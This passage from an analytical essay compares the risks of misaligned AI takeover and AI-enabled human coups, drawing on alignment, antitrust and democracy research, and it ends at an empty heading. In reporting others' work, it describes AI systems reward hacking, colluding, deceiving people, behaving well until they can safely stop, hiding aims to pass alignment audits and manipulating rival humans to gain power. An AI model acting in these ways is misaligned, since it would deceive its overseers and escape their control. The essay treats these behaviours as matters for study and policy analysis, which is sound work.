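One critic replied that Davidson is right only if alignment is easy. Rewarding AI for outcomes, as OpenAI did with its o1 model, probably makes alignment harder, and the critic thought this would make a takeover more likely and more harmful. Another pointed out that neural networks often learn a different goal from the one their trainers intended. In one case, a system meant to identify tumours learned to identify rulers instead.

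Davidson doubts that AI will want anything truly alien, because he thinks people and AI systems learn many of the same concepts from the world. Shared concepts are a reason to expect that we could describe an AI's goals, but a much weaker reason to expect that we would like them. For example, "complete as many tasks as possible" is a clear goal, but a universe devoted to it might contain nothing that anyone would value.

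A deeper objection is that good behaviour in training may reveal very little about an AI's goals. A sufficiently capable AI with almost any long-term goal would behave well until it could safely stop, since its developers would retrain it if it behaved badly. Training would then reward good behaviour without favouring decent goals over others. Someone on Davidson's side asked for evidence that a current model would behave badly if researchers tricked it into believing it controlled the world. The critic he was addressing admitted that the model would probably stay in its kind character, but thought that one couldn't predict from this what a much more capable system would do.

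Critics also argued that human rulers at least want things that require other people, since beyond their physical needs, people mostly want to be loved, admired or feared. A dictator might also care little about distant galaxies, so conditions could be terrible near him and good elsewhere. Neither point is very reassuring, because a dictator might prefer AI companions to people, and one who wanted to live as long as possible might claim distant stars as a store of energy instead of leaving them to others.

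### How AI systems behave when they act alone

Davidson was writing about the models of early 2025, so the premise that AI systems are decent needs checking against newer ones. The evidence from that period was also mixed. A LessWrong commenter collected experiments in which language models played games that test cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other, GPT-3.5 cooperated about 65% of the time and people about 37%. In a repeated version, GPT-4 never cooperated again with a partner who had betrayed it once. In a donation game, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents learned to cooperate, while groups of GPT-4o agents ended up refusing to help one another. The models also had nothing at stake, because they couldn't spend their winnings.

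Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes large advances within a year in AI systems' autonomy and hacking ability. In 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, about recent incidents of AI systems colluding and deceiving people. They also discussed how AI might progress from reward hacking (earning reward in ways its trainers did not intend) to a takeover.

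Researchers disagree about how serious the problem of misalignment is. At an early 2026 meeting of people who work on AI risk, some thought that developers had substantially reduced the worrying behaviour of models trained by reinforcement learning. Others thought that current models are meaningfully misaligned, and that the same faults would be extremely dangerous in more capable models.

Deception by AI systems is evidence against the claim that they are more honest than people, but it is harder to infer from this how they would rule. Suppose an agent breaks into a server to improve its test score. It has ignored the limits its developers set, which makes an AI takeover look more likely. By Davidson's own correction, the break-in would be only moderate evidence that the agent has bad values. But if it broke in because training had taught it to care about the score above everything else,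 it has the kind of narrow drive he was worried about. It would be useful to test whether the agent stops when cheating would injure someone.

A fair comparison with people would also need rates of misbehavior. Many employees cheat when a target matters to them and nobody is looking, and a model that handles millions of tasks will produce many incidents even if it rarely misbehaves. But copies of a model share its flaws, so a flaw that makes one copy dishonest might make thousands dishonest at once.

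The reports of collusion and deception weaken Davidson's first premise but do not overturn it. It now seems safer to claim only that AI systems usually behave well in conversation, where people have rated them for it. Their behaviour is less reassuring when they work alone towards a measurable goal, and that is probably a better guide to what they would do with power.

### How much value AI rulers might achieve

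In December 2023, Greenblatt guessed that AI systems that took over would achieve 10% to 30% of the value that humans would achieve if they stayed in control. The estimate, from the discussion under Barnett's *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?* (2023), assumes that a takeover has happened and covers what the rulers would do with the universe's resources over the very long run. Greenblatt thought that handing the universe to aliens would preserve more, 50% to 90%.

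Barnett found it bizarre to trust aliens more than AI, since developers train AI on human writing and will try to align it. Greenblatt replied that a successful takeover is strong evidence that developers failed to create the AI they wanted. He imagined systems that spent the equivalent of 100 million years predicting text, after which developers selected them for results in ways that favoured tricking their overseers. Barnett didn't think a takeover was such strong evidence, and argued that evolution also selects for deception.

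Barnett estimated that unaligned AI built straight away would achieve about 15% of the value of aligned AI built straight away, which is within Greenblatt's range. Neither figure rests on much analysis. Barnett said he hadn't thought much about the exact numbers, and Greenblatt had spent perhaps one working day on the question.

Greenblatt's estimate also doesn't show that AI takeover is worse than human takeover, because his baseline is human control in general, and a dictator would probably do worse than that. If a dictator would achieve 40% of the value of ordinary human control, he would be better than AI rulers anywhere in Greenblatt's range of 10% to 30%. At 20%, the two takeovers would be about equally bad, and at 5%, the human takeover would be worse. Someone can therefore accept Greenblatt's estimate and still agree with Davidson.

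### Extinction

AI takeover looks much worse if the main concern is people dying. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt guesses that an AI takeover would kill around half of living people, on average, and have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction. He finds near-certain extinction implausible. Elsewhere, he explains that AI systems might give at least a little weight to what living people want. But he thinks hundreds of millions of people, and possibly billions, could still die if the systems had to fight for control.

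Others expect more deaths. One reply put the average death toll at about 89% of the population, on the grounds that people would fight back and the result would probably be either relatively few deaths or extinction. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment. According to Axios, he wrote that in that case "most people could die".

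A human ruler has less reason than a misaligned AI to kill everyone, since he probably wants subjects, admirers or company. With the earlier probabilities of 10% for AI takeover and 5% for human takeover, Greenblatt's guess implies that the average person has a 5% chance of dying in an AI takeover. A human takeover would have to kill everyone to create the same risk. On person-affecting views, this is a strong reason to prioritize preventing AI takeover.

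Extinction makes less difference to someone who cares mainly about the very long run. Greenblatt thinks that a complete AI takeover would be about as bad whether or not people survived it, because AI systems would control nearly all of the universe's resources either way. One LessWrong commenter disagreed, arguing that survivors under a dictator still have some chance of a better future, unlike an extinct species. But that chance could be tiny if the dictator had locked in his rule.

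### Suffering

Human takeover looks worse to people who care most about preventing extreme suffering. Some people would torture others for its own sake, while most goals give an AI no reason to torture anyone once it is in control. In the comments on *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?*, the 2026 debate on LessWrong, Herd guesses that less than 1% of people are plainly sadistic towards most beings that can feel, though he accepts that the share is higher among the powerful.

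Even a small chance of a sadistic ruler can greatly lower the expected value of a human takeover. Suppose 95% of possible human rulers would produce a future worth 40 points and 5% would produce one worth −500. The average is 13, which is worse than AI rulers who reliably achieve 20. If only 2% would produce the −500 future, the average would be about 29, and human rulers would be better. The comparison depends as much on how bad the worst futures would be as on how likely they are, and there is very little evidence about either.

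A ruler can be cruel without enjoying it. A sarcastic comment on the same debate imagined a world run by good people that has no torture, only "incentives" for bad people to improve. The incentives make the bad people's lives hell, but the rulers regard this as their free choice.

AI takeover is safer in this respect only if the AI is indifferent to us. Training on human writing could give it a distorted version of human values, so that it wanted to keep people around but had a terrible idea of how to treat them. One LessWrong commenter similarly argued that a partly aligned AI could be worse than one with alien goals. Even an indifferent AI might cause suffering as a by-product, for example by running huge numbers of conscious digital workers without caring how they felt.

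### Moral diversity

Either takeover could put everything under one set of values. That would remove one way a diverse society might do well even if most people in it are selfish. Greenblatt expects most of the future's value to come from people who deliberately try to create it. He imagines that 10% of people want to use vast amounts of computing power for the good of others, while the other 90% compete for status and want things like land on Earth or the best-looking stars. The altruists could buy most of the computing power cheaply because hardly anyone else would want it.

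Under one ruler, nobody has resources of their own to make that trade. A ruler picked at random would have a one in ten chance of being such an altruist, and the people who seize power are unlikely to be a random sample. This part of Greenblatt's case for human control therefore gives little reason to prefer a human takeover. His other main reason is that thoughtful people who reflected for long enough would come to agree with one another, and largely with him. That could still favour a human ruler, but only one who is thoughtful and willing to reflect.

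An AI might take in more moral perspectives than any one person, because it learns from the writing of millions of people. But its developers decide which of those perspectives to reward, and Davidson notes that today's training favours liberal Western standards. If thousands of copies of one model took over together, they would probably agree about most things and have little reason to correct one another.

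Some possible futures are hard to classify as either a human takeover or a misaligned AI takeover. Several people and AI systems might divide the available resources and respect one another's property. A ruler might build an AI to carry out his values and then lose the ability to change what it does. An AI might control everything but be strongly committed to listening to people. The last is an AI takeover if nobody intended it, but it could leave ordinary people with more influence than a human dictator would.

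## How misalignment risk and power concentration affect each other

The chances of a human takeover and of a misaligned AI takeover depend partly on each other. Better alignment makes an AI takeover less likely, but it also gives a would-be dictator a tool he can trust. A race for power leaves developers less time to check that their systems are safe, which makes an AI takeover more likely.

### Two versions of one threat

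Davidson and colleagues describe AI takeovers and AI-enabled coups as nearly the same sequence of events. In both, people build superhuman AI, which then seizes power. It does so for itself in a takeover, because it is misaligned and seeks power, and for the small group that controls it in a coup. Detailed scenarios for one also apply to the other, since an AI that could hack an army's drones for a chief executive could also hack them for its own purposes. Davidson and colleagues suggest that researchers could make AI takeover scenarios more concrete by working out coup scenarios first, because a large literature already covers coups and the weak points of particular institutions.

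The parallel does not hold for the middle step. A misaligned AI needs no human conspirator, whereas a coup needs a person willing to attempt it, and fear of prison may stop that person. A small group controls an AI only if the AI obeys it, so an AI fully under the group's control cannot also be seeking power for itself.

Both risks fall if AI turns out to be less capable than people expect. Easier alignment lowers only the risk of an AI takeover.

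### How alignment helps would-be rulers

AI that is aligned with its operator would not refuse orders or leak plans as human accomplices can, so achieving this kind of alignment would make a coup more likely to succeed and might tempt more people to try one.

Fear of misalignment discourages people from using AI to seize power, and 80,000 Hours lists it among the reasons why power might stay distributed. Suppose an official would gain 1 unit of value from a successful coup and lose 4 if the AI betrayed him, and nothing else could go wrong. He would expect to gain overall only if he put the chance of betrayal below 20%. Alignment research that lowered his estimate from 30% to 10% would make the coup look worthwhile to him.

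A company that wrongly convinced everyone that its AI was safe would remove this deterrent without removing the danger of an AI takeover.

Developers could make alignment less useful to plotters by training AI to refuse to help anybody seize power, including the developer. In the discussion under Davidson and colleagues' post, a commenter asked why companies should ever train a "helpful-only" model, one without safeguards that does whatever its user asks. A respondent agreed that companies could plausibly do without such models internally, making special versions for safety tests when needed and deleting them afterwards.

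Another commenter worried about giving AI its own values to defend, because nobody could change those values if they turned out to be terrible. An AI that refuses to help with a coup but still accepts correction and shutdown would avoid much of this problem. But because it accepts correction, a plotter who controlled its training could remove the refusal.

### How the pursuit of power weakens safety work

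An AI race would have much higher stakes if the winner could dominate everyone else, so developers and governments would have more reason to hurry and less time for testing. 80,000 Hours warns that even publicity about power concentration could start a scramble, since people who think their rivals are about to seize power may try to do it first.

A commenter on the coup post imagined leaders responding cynically to the risk by installing allies at AI companies and speeding up the race with China, so that if anyone staged a coup, it would be their own side. A reply pointed out that this can work for only one small group, and that allies often fall out. Most leaders would therefore do better to support protections that bind everyone, though they may not see this while they think they are winning.

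Secrecy increases both risks. A chief executive who wants to hide a plot has to keep outsiders away from the training records and the most capable models, and those outsiders are also the most likely to notice a misaligned model. To make an AI secretly loyal to him, he might have to train it to reason about how to hide its aims and pass alignment audits, which are tests for hidden goals. A misaligned system could use the same skills against him. He might also deploy AI widely without proper safeguards, or follow its advice on plans he does not fully understand.

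A misaligned AI could also use ambitious people to gain power for itself. It might offer several of them help against their rivals and gain influence with each deal. One participant in the discussion compared this to the conquistadors, who gained power in the Americas partly by exploiting local rivalries. Rules that stop people from gaining power illegitimately would make this strategy harder, because people could safely accept fewer of the AI's offers.

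Concentrating power could also make AI development safer. 80,000 Hours accepts that a sole developer would face no competitive pressure to skimp on safety. If only one actor had dangerous capabilities, fewer people could use AI to make biological weapons, and if one country held all the power, great powers could no longer go to war. But these benefits come only once power is concentrated, and the struggle to get there could push competitors to take larger risks than they take now.

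### Would a coup prevent an AI takeover?

Davidson and colleagues argue that even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, it would still be worth working to prevent, because so few people are doing so. A commenter replied that, on this assumption, a human takeover might be the best outcome for humanity. The commenter reasoned that a dictator would end the AI race, which creates most of the danger, and that losing 10% of the future's value for certain is better than a 30% chance of losing all of it.

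This reply assumes that a coup is just as likely to succeed in a world heading for an AI takeover as in any other, but Finnveden argues that it is less likely. Someone attempting a coup has to rely on AI to seize power, and can't easily use people to supervise it, because most people would oppose the plan. A misaligned AI could then keep the power for itself. If the AI hands power to the plotter instead, alignment was probably going well, which would make an AI takeover unlikely anyway.

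Suppose the chance of an AI takeover is 30% overall, but only 5% in the cases where a coup would succeed. A successful coup would then reduce the future's value by 10% while preventing an expected loss of 5%. According to Finnveden, coups mostly replace futures in which nobody would have taken over.

Finnveden also thinks that little risk of an AI takeover would remain after a completed coup. The coup would end the race inside that country, and the AI's obedience would be evidence that developers had solved alignment. Another participant doubted this for three reasons:

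- The race between countries would continue.
- A misaligned AI might keep a human leader in place for as long as he was useful.
- A world that had failed to prevent a coup, which almost nobody wants, had probably neglected basic work on alignment too.

The second doubt greatly weakens the evidence from a successful coup. Suppose the AI was equally likely to be aligned or misaligned before the coup, and that an aligned AI would hand over power 90% of the time. If a misaligned AI would appear to hand over power only 10% of the time, a successful coup raises the probability that the AI is aligned to 90%. If a misaligned AI would keep the leader as a figurehead half the time, the probability rises only to about 64%.

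Finnveden replied that AI would already have to be very capable for such a coup to work. A country with a large lead could probably then end the international race, and a leader willing to seize control of his own country would probably be willing to do so. He conceded that this argument fails if the race is close. He also thought part of the disagreement was about definitions, since it could count as either a human or an AI takeover if AI systems kept a leader in place until they no longer needed him.

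His argument is a good answer to the claim that coups would protect us from misaligned AI. It is much less reassuring about what would follow a coup, because the new ruler would rely on AI systems that few people had been able to check. Finnveden agrees that anyone who thinks a human takeover is only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover should check whether each measure against coups makes an AI takeover more likely.

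### A two-by-two example

Suppose alignment has an 80% chance of success, and there is a 10% chance that a small group gains control of the most capable AI and uses it to try to take over. For simplicity, assume the two are independent and any alignment failure leads to an AI takeover.

| | Control is shared | Control is concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| **Alignment succeeds** | 72%: no takeover | 8%: human takeover |
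| **Alignment fails** | 18%: AI takeover | 2%: AI takeover |

The total risk of a takeover is 28%. If *a* is the chance that alignment succeeds and *c* is the chance that control is concentrated:

Total takeover risk = 1 − a × (1 − c)

Raising the chance of alignment from 80% to 90% halves the risk of an AI takeover, from 20% to 10%. It raises the risk of a human takeover from 8% to 9%, because the AI obeys its operators more often. The total risk of takeover falls from 28% to 19%, but human takeover makes up almost half of it, up from less than a third.

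Better alignment might also tempt more people to try to seize power. If it doubled the chance of concentrated control to 20%, the risk of a human takeover would be 18% and the total risk of takeover would still be 28%. Alignment research would then have changed the likely kind of takeover but not the overall risk. Nobody knows how strongly people would respond to better alignment, but the effect would have to be this large to cancel the benefit.

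The balance also depends on how bad each outcome would be. If the chance of concentrated control stays at 10%, better alignment increases expected harm only if a human takeover is more than ten times as bad as an AI takeover. Davidson argues that a human takeover might be worse, but gives no reason to think it would be close to ten times as bad.

Work against power concentration is more valuable when alignment is likely to succeed. Halving the chance of concentrated control lowers the total risk by 4 percentage points if alignment has an 80% chance of success, but by only 1 point if alignment has a 20% chance. Someone who expects alignment to fail can therefore reasonably give power concentration little attention.

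The least realistic assumption is that the chance of alignment is independent of whether control is concentrated. If a plotter's shortcuts lowered that chance to 50% whenever control was concentrated, the right-hand column would split into 5% for human takeover and 5% for AI takeover. The total would stay at 28%, but half of the plotters would lose power to their own AI.

### One project or several

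The sharpest conflict between the two risks is over whether governments should combine AI development into one project. A simple argument for combining it is that each additional project adds another chance for something to go wrong. If each of five projects had an independent 5% chance of losing control of a misaligned system, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 23%. In practice the chances would not be independent, because developers use similar methods and may overlook the same problems.

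Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concludes that centralising Western AGI development would be harmful overall because it would concentrate power. A single project would have no Western competitors to race against, but well-regulated competitors need not race recklessly. They can also compete on safety, by publishing research or exposing flaws in one another's systems.

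Centralising AI development could lengthen or shorten the United States' lead over China. Pooling the West's chips in one project might lengthen it, which could let the United States slow down later to do safety work. But bureaucracy might slow the project, and China might respond by centralising too or by blockading Taiwan. Pausing at the crucial moment would also be politically harder if the government had justified the project by the need to beat China.

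The effect on security is just as uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them, but it would be a more tempting target, and spies might attack it earlier. If it grew large enough, it could also have more staff and buildings to defend than several smaller projects combined.

A single project could limit its power by letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. However, Forethought notes that a government could reverse this policy, whereas rival developers have to offer good products to survive. A more favourable guess about misalignment, from the discussion under the coup post, is that a single project would reduce the risk of AI takeover but increase the risk of human takeover. If that is right, the choice between one project and several depends on the size of each effect, which nobody has measured.

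A single AGI project might be safer if several countries shared control of it. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* compares a coalition of democracies with a project run by the United States alone, and argues that the coalition would reduce the risk of a dictatorship by constraining each member. Conjecture's *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* goes further and proposes a single secure, internationally backed facility that alone could train models above a certain amount of computing power. That would end racing if every country complied, but no second project could check the facility's work.

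According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), if such a project succeeded and alignment were achievable, the project's governing board would by default decide whom or what the AI obeys. A large enough intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, could then turn the project into a de facto world government. This possibility strengthens the case for a project led by several democratic governments under a temporary agreement that they would renegotiate after a set number of years.

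Forethought argues that giving the rest of the world representation would matter much less than avoiding a single ruler. Going from one person in charge to a hundred million people with representation is a hundred-millionfold increase, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion is only about a tenfold increase. These ratios understate the exclusion of billions of people, who would still have no say in who governed them.

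Forethought also warns that excluded countries could steal the models, attack the project or take shortcuts on safety to avoid being ruled by it. A project meant to end the race might then make the race more reckless. To reduce this risk, Forethought recommends giving these countries large benefits and credible guarantees of their sovereignty.

### Whether wide access is more dangerous

Herd prefers concentrated power mainly because it would be dangerous to give many people AI that can invent weapons and build better AI. If a billion people had such systems and one in a million wanted to cause a catastrophe, there would be a thousand attackers. Defenders would have to be ready for weapons nobody had seen before, and whoever attacked first might win.

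He adds that preventing these attacks would require close monitoring of computers and factories everywhere. Whoever ran the monitoring would hold enormous power, so wide access might still concentrate power. His reasoning also depends partly on misalignment, because the more people have advanced AI, the more chances there are for someone to build a system that escapes control. He says he would be undecided without that danger.

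His argument is strongest against giving everyone unrestricted access, which is only one alternative to rule by a few. Another is to have several regulated developers check one another's models. 80,000 Hours argues that sharing well-safeguarded models more widely would help society defend itself and need not increase catastrophic misuse. Herd himself thinks that wide access to today's open models probably makes the world safer.

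Monitoring could also be divided so that no single group is in charge. Herd suggests that AI systems anyone could verify might answer security questions while keeping other information private. Such a system would be difficult to build, but so would a dictatorship that reliably protects everyone. His case for concentration therefore depends heavily on his optimism about how rulers would behave.

### Measures that affect both risks

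| Measure | Risk of misaligned AI takeover | Risk of power concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Independent alignment audits | Falls | Falls |
| Security against tampering with models | Falls | Falls |
| Clear limits on AI in government and the military | Falls | Falls |
| Openness about capabilities and large uses of computing power | Probably falls | Falls |
| Training AI to obey only its operator | Falls | Rises |
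| A single national project | Uncertain | Rises |
| Open release of the most capable models | Probably rises | Probably falls, unless a new weapon lets one user take over |
| A halt to superintelligence | Falls | Falls, unless the enforcers abuse their power |

Some measures reduce both risks, mostly because someone plotting to seize power and a misaligned AI would need to do the same things. Either might tamper with the next model's training to give it hidden goals, which strong security and audits would make harder. Clear rules for what military AI may do would also make it harder for either to exploit an ambiguous order.

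Openness is more disputed. According to a reply defending the coup post, someone who trusted one company to win the race and solve alignment might fear that transparency would get in that company's way, but no company or project deserves that much trust.

Misalignment risk and power concentration both start with superintelligence, so halting its development would block both. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the danger of coups might persuade people to slow AI development even if they see no strong evidence of misalignment. A commenter similarly thought the public might find a coup easier to understand than misalignment.

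But a halt would not stop leaders from using existing AI for surveillance and propaganda, and somebody would have to enforce it. If the enforcers secretly continued the research, they would have no competitors and few outsiders able to judge their work. Dividing inspections among rival governments would make secret research harder. MAGIC would have the same weakness by design, because it would allow advanced development in only one facility, and whoever controlled that facility would have more power than before.

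## How AI ethics, antitrust and democracy researchers see the problem

Most of the arguments about dictators and lock-in come from AI safety researchers, who study catastrophic risks from AI. Researchers in AI ethics, antitrust and democracy also study AI and power, but they start from today's companies and governments. If they are right, the power that firms and rulers already hold may deserve more attention than the possibility of permanent rule by a few people, and existing laws and movements may be the best defence against both.

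### AI ethics and critical technology research

AI ethics researchers have long studied harms such as biased hiring software, and many now trace those harms to corporate power. In *Artificial Power*, the AI Now Institute's main report on the subject, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) argue that AI is "fundamentally about concentration of power in the hands of Big Tech". They study the whole industry rather than individual products, and care less about whether ChatGPT is useful than about whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society.

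They trace the problem to around 2012, when AI researchers realised that existing algorithms improved greatly with more data and computing power. Large technology companies already had both, and most other developers have depended on them since. *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, a chapter of a 2025 AI Now Institute report, describes how Microsoft gave OpenAI cheap computing in return for billions of dollars in cloud commitments and a share of OpenAI's future revenue.

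In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model comparable to OpenAI's latest at a fraction of the computing cost. The AI Now Institute argued that this would not weaken the cloud companies. If computing stays scarce, they profit from controlling it, and if it becomes cheap, they can deliver more AI at lower cost to customers who already use their software. This is plausible, but since the same firms would profit either way, neither outcome is strong evidence for the argument. A better test is whether the leading firms change. The institute's 2025 list of leading firms was Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, and all but Microsoft signed the White House accord in September 2026.

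The harms this literature describes are already happening. In Georgia, electricity bills rose by 37% in less than two years as data centres increased demand. Indiana exempts data centres from sales tax on electricity, and the lost revenue from one large centre could exceed $1.7 billion over fifty years. Brennan and colleagues also describe employers and immigration authorities using AI on people who cannot opt out or appeal.

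These researchers consider worker organising the clearest way to resist, because employees can influence how their employers use AI. They also want firm legal limits on the most harmful uses of AI, regulation that doesn't let companies evaluate themselves, alliances between campaigns on privacy, labour and national security, and public investment in innovation that isn't centred on AI.

Some of their economic claims now look wrong. In 2025 they wrote that AI lacked a consistent revenue stream and that no profitable use was on the horizon. In August 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*). That doesn't show that AI is profitable, and there could still be a bubble, but customers are clearly paying for the technology.

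### Antitrust and competition economics

Competition researchers study markets. They want to know whether a few firms can raise prices, exclude rivals or control something that everyone else needs. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, examine the market for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Training such a model is very expensive, but serving one more customer costs little:

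Average cost per user = training cost ÷ number of users + cost of serving one user

Suppose training a model costs $1 billion and serving each user costs $5. A firm with 10 million users pays $105 per user, while a firm with 200 million pays $10. The larger firm can charge a price that would bankrupt the smaller one. Economists call this drop in cost per user an economy of scale. Foundation models also have economies of scope, because the same model can check code, plan holidays and give health advice.

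Scale matters more as training becomes more expensive. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing for frontier models roughly tripled every year for 15 years. If a frontier model costs $10 billion and the market yields $100 billion a year to pay for training, the market can support ten developers. If training costs triple each year while the market only doubles, it can support about two after four years. If the market also triples each year, it can still support ten. Korinek and Vipra do not know whether training costs or the market will grow faster.

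The market Korinek and Vipra describe was also very competitive. When they first drafted their paper in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a large lead. By November 2024, 16 developers had surpassed the original GPT-4, and users comparing answers preferred OpenAI's best model to Google's only about 55% of the time. Prices barely covered the cost of running the models. But search engines and social networks also began with years of fierce competition and heavy losses before a few survivors took most of the market, a process Korinek and Vipra call "tipping".

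Foundation models lack one of the forces that tipped those markets, because a ChatGPT user gains little when other people join. But better models help a company develop the next ones faster, and this feedback loop could be a stronger force.

A company can also gain power by owning several stages of production. Korinek and Vipra warn that a cloud provider with its own models could use its control over computing to hurt a rival developer that depends on it. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman divide the industry into four layers, from chips at the bottom through cloud computing and models to applications, and find the most concentration in the lower ones. They propose rules like those that governments have long applied to railways, telephones and electricity. A company might have to keep its cloud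 business separate from its other AI businesses, or serve competitors on equal terms. Governments could also offer computing as a public option.

Korinek and Vipra favour some of the same measures, along with stronger powers to block takeovers. To slow the feedback loop, they suggest requiring leading companies to share research results and give outsiders early access to their best tools. This approach can be too slow. The European Union's Digital Markets Act places special duties on dominant platforms, but only after a company has met the criteria for three years, and the market Korinek and Vipra studied changed completely in 14 months.

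### Democracy research

Political scientists and economists who study democracy look at how AI changes the relationship between rulers and the public. Some of the best evidence comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues matched records of more than 9,000 episodes of unrest with almost three million government contracts. Local authorities bought more facial recognition after unrest in their area. In places that had bought more of it, weather that usually brings people out to protest led to less unrest than elsewhere. Companies that won these contracts then developed more software, including products for private customers.

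The study suggests that autocrats and AI firms can strengthen each other with fairly modest technology. It is weaker evidence that AI makes regimes last longer, since fewer protests could mean people are resisting in other ways.

AI can also weaken democracies without anyone seizing power. In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Doug Kriner sent about 35,000 emails to American state legislators, some written by people and others by GPT-3, an early language model. *How AI Threatens Democracy* (*Journal of Democracy*, 2023) reports that legislators replied to both kinds equally often on three of six issues, and only about two percentage points less often to the AI's emails on the other three. If legislators can't tell real constituents from fake ones, they will find it harder to know what voters want.

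In *Power and Progress* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that new technology raises wages only when it makes an extra worker more valuable to an employer. A factory that needs only one caretaker has enormous output per worker but no reason to hire a second. Britain's early textile factories made their owners rich, while workers' incomes hardly rose for almost a century. Wages grew later, when new industries needed more labour and workers had formed unions and won political rights. Acemoglu and Johnson want to rebuild that kind of countervailing power, break up the largest technology companies, tax digital advertising and change taxes that favour machines over workers.

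Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders are more optimistic about AI itself. In *Rewiring Democracy* (2025), they argue that AI increases the power of whoever uses it, whether citizens' groups, legislatures or autocrats. They favour "public AI", models that public bodies develop under democratic control, as an alternative to corporate systems. They also want democracies to resist harmful uses of AI and to reform their institutions before AI strains them further.

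### Four points of comparison

| | AI ethics | Antitrust | Democracy research | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When is the harm? | Now | Now, but growing | Now, especially in autocracies | Mostly in the future |
| Degree or threshold? | Degree | Degree, but markets can tip | Degree | A threshold beyond which people cannot recover |
| Whom do they distrust most? | Technology companies and their political allies | Dominant firms | Autocrats and, for some, technology billionaires | Heads of state, heads of AI companies, and AI itself |
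| Do they expect very powerful AI? | Mostly not soon | Divided | Divided | Mostly yes |

Individuals do not always fit these categories. Contributors to *Artificial Power* included Sitaraman, Vipra and Andrew Strait of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies dangerous capabilities. Vipra wrote her paper with Korinek partly during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, where many researchers work on catastrophic risk.

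The last row of the table explains much of the disagreement in the others. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate by Acemoglu that generative AI will add only 0.07% a year to growth over a decade. They write that market concentration in AI would then be a footnote in economic history. But if AI could do all cognitive work, the market for foundation models would be the entire economy, and whoever controlled it would have unprecedented political power. An antitrust economist who expects the second outcome has nearly the same worry as a safety researcher.

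Whether researchers see power concentration as a matter of degree or of crossing a threshold affects what they count as success. If a new law cuts the largest firm's market share from 60% to 40%, most antitrust researchers would see an improvement. A safety researcher would ask whether the law made permanent control any less likely, and it might not if the firm still had the only system able to automate an army. Stead and Hobbs accept that inequality and repression already cause severe harm and death, but they do not treat every concentration of power as an extreme risk.

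### Does talk of future despots distract from present power?

Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that stories about superintelligence shift attention from "present systems of control toward distant catastrophe". It cites Britain's AI safety body and parts of the European Union's AI Act as signs that political effort is going into speculative risks. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that warnings of catastrophe help AI companies attract investors and customers by making flawed products look all-powerful. It says these warnings also feed the idea of an arms race with China and reduce policy debate to whether AI should go faster or slower.

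Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the claim about distraction in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three survey experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about AI destroying humanity made readers more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which still worried them more than catastrophe did. This is good evidence against distraction among the public, but the experiments could not measure how lawmakers spend their time or how foundations spend their money.

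The claim that such warnings help the companies is stronger for rogue AI than for power concentration. A warning that a model might escape everyone's control can also advertise how capable the model is. The benefit to a company is less obvious when researchers name its chief executive as a possible dictator. But a developer can use fear of someone else's dictatorship to argue that it must stay ahead because China or a less scrupulous rival would otherwise win, and to ask for subsidies and lighter regulation. Someone who writes about AI-enabled coups without asking who would use the argument this way could strengthen one of the actors they fear.

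Critics also doubt that very powerful AI is coming. The AI Now Institute cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. New approaches could still produce it, and the survey dates from early 2025, before the coding agents that now write most of Anthropic's code. Doubt about AGI is still a legitimate reason to lower estimates of the probability of extreme power concentration, but not to ignore the risk unless that probability becomes tiny.

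### What existing frameworks may miss

Safety researchers such as Stead and Hobbs reply that the older approaches rely on rulers and companies continuing to need other people, and that AI could end that need. An antitrust ruling, for example, depends on officials who will enforce it and executives who would rather comply than go to prison.

This is a serious problem for Acemoglu and Johnson's remedy. By their own account, British workers gained a share of the profits partly because later industries needed them. If AI could do almost any job, unions would have much less to bargain with, and campaigns like those that succeeded in the nineteenth century might fail.

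Using antitrust law to break up an AI monopoly reduces the danger from company heads much more than the danger from heads of state, because they can still buy AI from several competing suppliers.

The Future of Life Institute, which works on extreme risks from technology, issued a call for grant proposals titled *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*. It discouraged proposals that simply extended existing measures against concentration or dismissed the rapid progress of AI. But the 13 projects it funded include a framework for American antitrust agencies and one that will measure AI's role in autocratization, so in practice the institute drew on both antitrust and democracy research.

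AI ethics researchers point out that people can lose the power to refuse instructions long before a machine replaces them. Korinek and Vipra describe American hospitals where nurses may overrule an algorithm's assessment with a doctor's approval, but face penalties if the algorithm turns out to be right. A nurse will often follow the machine even when she thinks it is wrong. An official who faced the same penalties might carry out an order that he would once have questioned. Brennan and colleagues see another early case in the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which they accuse of breaking up the federal government and raiding citizens' data in the name of efficiency.

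Both sides could be right about different periods. Strikes, lawsuits and elections would probably lose much of their force once rulers no longer needed people, as safety researchers fear. That makes it more important to use them while they still work. For example, nurses or civil servants would find it hard to win a union contract with a protected right to overrule an AI system after their employer had stopped needing them.

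### Where the remedies agree and conflict

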